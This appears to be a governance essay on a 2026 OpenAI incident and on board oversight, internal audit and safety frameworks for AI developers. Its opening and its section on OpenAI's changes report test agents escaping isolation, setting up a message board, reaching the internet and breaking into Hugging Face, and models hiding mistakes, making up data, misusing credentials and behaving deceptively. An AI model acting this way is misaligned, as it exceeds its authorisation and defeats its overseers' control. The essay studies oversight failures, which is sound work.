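A team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who could have acted on these early signs were elsewhere in the company. When the shared service failed in July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security breach, closed the routes they had found and allowed the tests to resume two days later. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, and the agents created another one within days.

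The decision on June 27 is harder to excuse, because the responders had connected the suspicious activity with both the test and the message board. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff could not complete such tests if they stopped whenever they saw it. But these agents were operating outside their assigned task, and that was a reason to stop the test even if nobody could yet tell how dangerous the activity was.

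OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary published the same day it used "should have", which is the better description. As at Boeing before the first 737 MAX crash, several people knew parts of the problem and nobody put them together. OpenAI's staff also rated the danger too low after an alarm had gone off.

### What the committee knew

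The public record shows the committee was involved after the incident. When OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. In the technical report, OpenAI added that the investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance, which includes the committee and an internal group of safety leaders.

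No public evidence shows what the committee knew beforehand. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures of isolation or had any part in the decisions that preceded the break-in. Directors may have heard about the message board in May and accepted management's assurances. It seems more likely that they heard nothing, since the leaders of the July response did not know about it either, but this is a guess.

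Kolter's right to information would not have solved the problem. It covers what the company's board receives, so it is of little use if a warning never gets past the on-call staff. The committee's best-known routine, a briefing before each major release, would not have helped much either, because the main model was not being prepared for release.

The committee was still responsible for overseeing the tests, because the agreement with California gives it oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. OpenAI's written rules were less clear. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with Californian and European law, applied mainly to models released outside the company and covered internal models only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight. An older policy, the Preparedness Framework, did cover internal use, but OpenAI had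 not updated it since April 2025.

A director could have asked in June whether any model had ever reached something OpenAI meant to keep it away from. At least one team knew the answer was yes. The director could then have asked who had the authority to stop a test and what would make them use it. Neither question requires knowledge of computer security. The difficulty is getting the question to the people who know the answer, a problem similar to that of the Shuttle managers who never heard about requests for pictures of Columbia's wing.

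Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so their analysis covers how the models behaved, not what staff decided in May and June. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, more raw evidence than most outside reviewers received in the earlier cases. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response to the early signs.

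MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter from a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asking the US government to open an investigation that OpenAI would not control. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. The minutes of the committee's meetings from May to July would settle most of the uncertainty.

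### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the model that had led the attack and stopped work on it. On August 18, the company also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until August 28.

Another reason was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the company had this evidence. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in thezvi's newsletter.

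The most useful change may be a new rule about when to pause an activity after an alert. On June 27 the test continued because staff saw no need to end it. Under the new rule, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. An hour in total would have been quick enough in July, when the agents regained internet access about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, but it might be far too slow for a faster attack. Monitoring also needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

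After another escape, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards it had adopted by then. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reported. The September escape shows that the first round of repairs had not been enough, but OpenAI reacted to unauthorised internet access much more strongly than its staff had in May.

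OpenAI began to disclose more after some outside pressure. In early September, researchers revealed that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour.

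OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models had hidden mistakes and made up data. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) adds that models had misused login credentials, moved files online and communicated between environments that should have been separate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. This process could matter more to directors than the public framework, because the committee needs to hear about a problem while the company can still prevent the harm.

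OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines issued on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. This would bring scrutiny forward to the stage where the summer's trouble began. But the company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour makes them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

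Also on September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorisation. Shelving a planned release is costly, so this is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy document would be. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

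In November four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The discussions with employees look especially valuable, because an assessor who had talked to the right team in late May could have learned about the message board without having to find it independently. How much the assessors can help the committee will depend on whether they can report such a finding directly to its members.

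### Two boards with mostly the same members

The committee belongs to the nonprofit so that its members will put the mission first. But in early September everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors owe duties to both, and a delay that serves the mission can cost the company a lot of money. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two directors recently appointed to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also ran companies that were notable OpenAI customers.

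The states had anticipated this problem in their agreements with OpenAI. Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California also required directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide this training, so the company is partly responsible for teaching directors to be independent of it.

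On September 9 Paul Christiano announced he was joining the committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and has evaluated advanced AI models for the US government. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. This appears to meet Delaware's condition several weeks before the deadline. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will not work on matters involving OpenAI or take part in any model evaluations.

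The foundation presented Christiano's appointment as bringing in someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify.

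OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the complaint about overlapping boards. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' profits on safety questions, so in principle both boards should reach the same decision. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee could delay models without a dispute. Directors who sit on both boards may also understand the business better than a separate group would. However, the rule about profits is hard to enforce, because a director who is influenced by the cost of a delay can nearly always give another reason for opposing it.

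For detecting failures, the overlap probably matters less than the committee's lack of staff. Even an independent director could not have acted on a message board that nobody had mentioned. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The board that questioned the mixers at Hanford had full-time engineers to read years of test results. OpenAI's committee is made up of part-time directors. Christiano's appointment adds another expert but no staff to go through the alerts.

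## Auditors and board duties for AI developers

The directors on OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model's release, but they work part-time and seem to have no staff to investigate for them. Large companies in older industries usually have internal auditors who do this work and report to the board instead of to managers. Several new rules and promises would bring auditors into AI companies as well.

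Auditors usually check an AI company against its safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model comes close to one. A safety framework does much the same job as a hazard analysis, so it can have the same gaps. An auditor who only checks whether the company follows its framework will not find those gaps.

### What internal auditors do

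Many companies divide up risk management using the Three Lines Model. Operating teams make the product and manage its day-to-day risks. Risk managers support those teams, but also monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine how well both groups are doing their jobs and report their findings to the board.

Suppose an AI company wants to know how well a new model can hack. Researchers run the test, and risk managers set the rules for isolating it from the internet. An internal auditor would check that the isolation worked and find out what happened to any alerts.

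Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should have internal auditors and that none seemed to have them. Part-time directors learn about risks from executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear. A head of risk can report how serious the risks are, but the board also needs a head of internal audit to tell it how far to trust that report. Schuett gives the example of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, but does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

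Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers, but they might be most useful in checking the tests that developers run on their models. Schuett lists several ways these tests can mislead. A company may never test for a particular dangerous ability, or a laboratory result may not hold in real use. The people who built the model have a reason to play down bad results, and a future model might deceive its testers.

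To guard against gaps in a company's testing, Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses what to test for, and find out through industry bodies what other developers test for. This part of the proposal is the most likely to reveal a failure that the company's framework does not list. It would have suited a case like Moerdijk, where other Shell sites had already seen the dangerous reaction, but it would not help with a danger that no company has met.

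Schuett acknowledges that audits would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might well have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Executives can also gain informal influence over formally independent auditors. Research in other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies spend more on auditors. Fraud is also very different from an unexpected ability in a trained model.

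### Where the auditors would look

Two years later, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked through the practical choices. Their comparison of what auditors could examine comes to this:

| Subject of the audit | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests reflect its real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
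| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection against theft | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low |

The Hugging Face break-in was mostly a failure of the systems around the models. Testing the isolation might not have revealed the previously unknown flaws that the agents used, but an auditor who read incident records and interviewed staff in June would have had a fair chance of learning that agents had already reached the internet. Gomez and colleagues list incident records and staff interviews among the information auditors could use, along with code and monitoring logs.

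Giving auditors wider access improves audits, but it also gives more people the chance to leak a company's secrets. A mixed arrangement may have advantages, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them can see.

Auditors also have to keep up with the company's releases. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release about three between annual audits. More frequent audits would catch more problems but would interrupt the safety staff more often.

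Auditors usually plan their work around the organisation's main risks, and the board approves the plan. This sends them where the danger seems greatest, but the plan can miss risks that the company has overlooked. Boeing's internal auditors based their plans on a yearly risk review that concentrated on production and finance, so they had little reason to examine an assumption about pilots. Auditors could instead visit every part of the business in turn, which wastes time on safe departments but also takes them to places that nobody considered dangerous. An AI company could reserve part of each year's plan for such visits.

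### Twelve safety frameworks compared

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has compared what twelve developers promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

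Seven of the companies scored as follows on three kinds of oversight:

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

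Only the South Korean company Naver matched OpenAI's score for a board committee. Anthropic's board received reports on its models but had no designated risk committee. OpenAI's two extreme scores fit what happened in 2026. Its framework let a board committee review management's decisions and let the board reverse them, but it provided no internal auditors to tell the directors when they might need to intervene.

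Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on searching for dangers they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the later version that SaferAI scored did not include that promise.

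These scores measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. Microsoft earned its 50% for stating that its framework falls under the company's ordinary governance, including internal audit. Most listed companies have internal auditors, so Meta, Amazon and Nvidia presumably do too, though those auditors may never examine a model's dangerous abilities. The researchers also could not judge whether a promised process was good. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

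Companies can also withdraw their commitments. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the words "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not, but it published a lengthy explanation. The scores do not reflect that revision.

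### What governments require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice. Under the code's eighth commitment, a company must make someone responsible for assessing how well it finds, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning those that could cause harm on a very large scale. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether internal auditors or an outside firm will do the work.

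The code comes closest of all these measures to requiring a search for overlooked hazards. Companies must consider risks beyond the few that the code specifies, and do some open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The assessor must examine how the company looks for risks as well as how it controls them. An assessor who found no overlooked hazard could still report that hardly anyone had been looking for one, and directors could act on that without understanding the models.

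American state laws depend more on what companies choose to promise. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

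Fines and audits give companies a reason to keep their safety commitments, but they also give them a reason to make fewer. A company that commits to controlling six dangers has more commitments it could break than a company that commits to controlling three. If auditors in Illinois measure a developer only against its own framework, a developer with a short list of dangers could receive a cleaner report than one with a thorough list. Auditors could avoid this by also reporting which dangers other developers test for that the audited developer does not.

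### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee hears from all three and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

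The accord contained no dates. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
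| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on directors is especially weak because the White House statement says only that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

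The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, while Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The government may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

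Even if every company keeps its word, the accord mainly checks for known dangers. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. That last danger had already caused several incidents during the summer, just as volcanic ash had stopped aircraft engines before it became a standard concern for engineers. The accord does not require the internal team or the auditor to look for dangers that no control covers yet.

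It could still give directors better information. The board committee is to receive reports directly from the auditors, so executives would have less chance to filter them. Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia all scored 10% or less for board oversight in SaferAI's comparison, and a committee that met regularly would be a considerable change for them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an unusual body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and that trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can change.

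Under the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic also consulted the trust about policy changes and gave it reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body beyond its board, and gave ten of the other companies 0%.

The trustees receive the same reports as the directors, so they probably wouldn't learn of a danger missing from the framework either. The trust's power to choose directors is more useful. It could appoint someone who has run hazard analyses for aircraft or reactors, and replace directors who rarely question what managers tell them. The trustees don't have to answer to investors who want a quick release, but they would need some way of knowing which directors ask good questions.

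### Buried knowledge and missing hazards

Supporters of audits can reply that compliance checks often uncover more than broken rules. Someone in the organisation usually knows about the failure that the official analysis omits, and auditors read records and interview staff. An auditor who compared the Nimrod's safety case with the aircraft would have found that the fire suppression equipment did not exist. OpenAI's framework listed models undermining safeguards as a risk, so an auditor who followed up that entry in June 2026 might have heard about the agents that had escaped in May.

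There is a strong case for audits, but finding a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed. Boeing's internal auditors repeatedly reported unauthorised removals of parts before the door plug blew out. The company revised its instructions, but the removals continued. Directors need to know how many times auditors have reported the same problem, because a repeated finding is also evidence that earlier fixes failed.

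A practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Schuett found few people with experience of both AI and internal audit, and recommended training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. METR, one of the best-known evaluators of AI models, sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. On December 3, the White House announced the deadlines under its accord, which left the six companies four weeks to hire an auditor.

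The shortage may also affect what auditors examine. Established firms know how to audit governance and computer security, but examining a model takes scarce specialists and can delay a release. A company in a hurry will be tempted to buy the audit that is easiest to staff, which is also least likely to reveal an unexpected ability. By 2028 a developer could have auditors working under the accord, the Illinois law and the European code, all checking the same controls. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can tire directors and still leave gaps.

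Looking for missing hazards is a different job, and a board would do better to commission it separately. The people doing it should be free to ignore the framework's categories, try the model in unusual settings, and follow up odd results that nobody has explained. They also need the expertise to recognize odd results, as the nuclear review boards' engineers could. Their success is hard to measure, because a year without a discovery could mean the model is safe or they searched badly.

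Ordinary auditors can help boards find unforeseen failures at little cost. A board could ask them to list every incident from the past year that did not fit any category in the safety framework. Auditors can compile this list from incident records and interviews without AI expertise. If a company running thousands of agents has no such incidents on record, the directors should ask who kept the records and whether they are complete.
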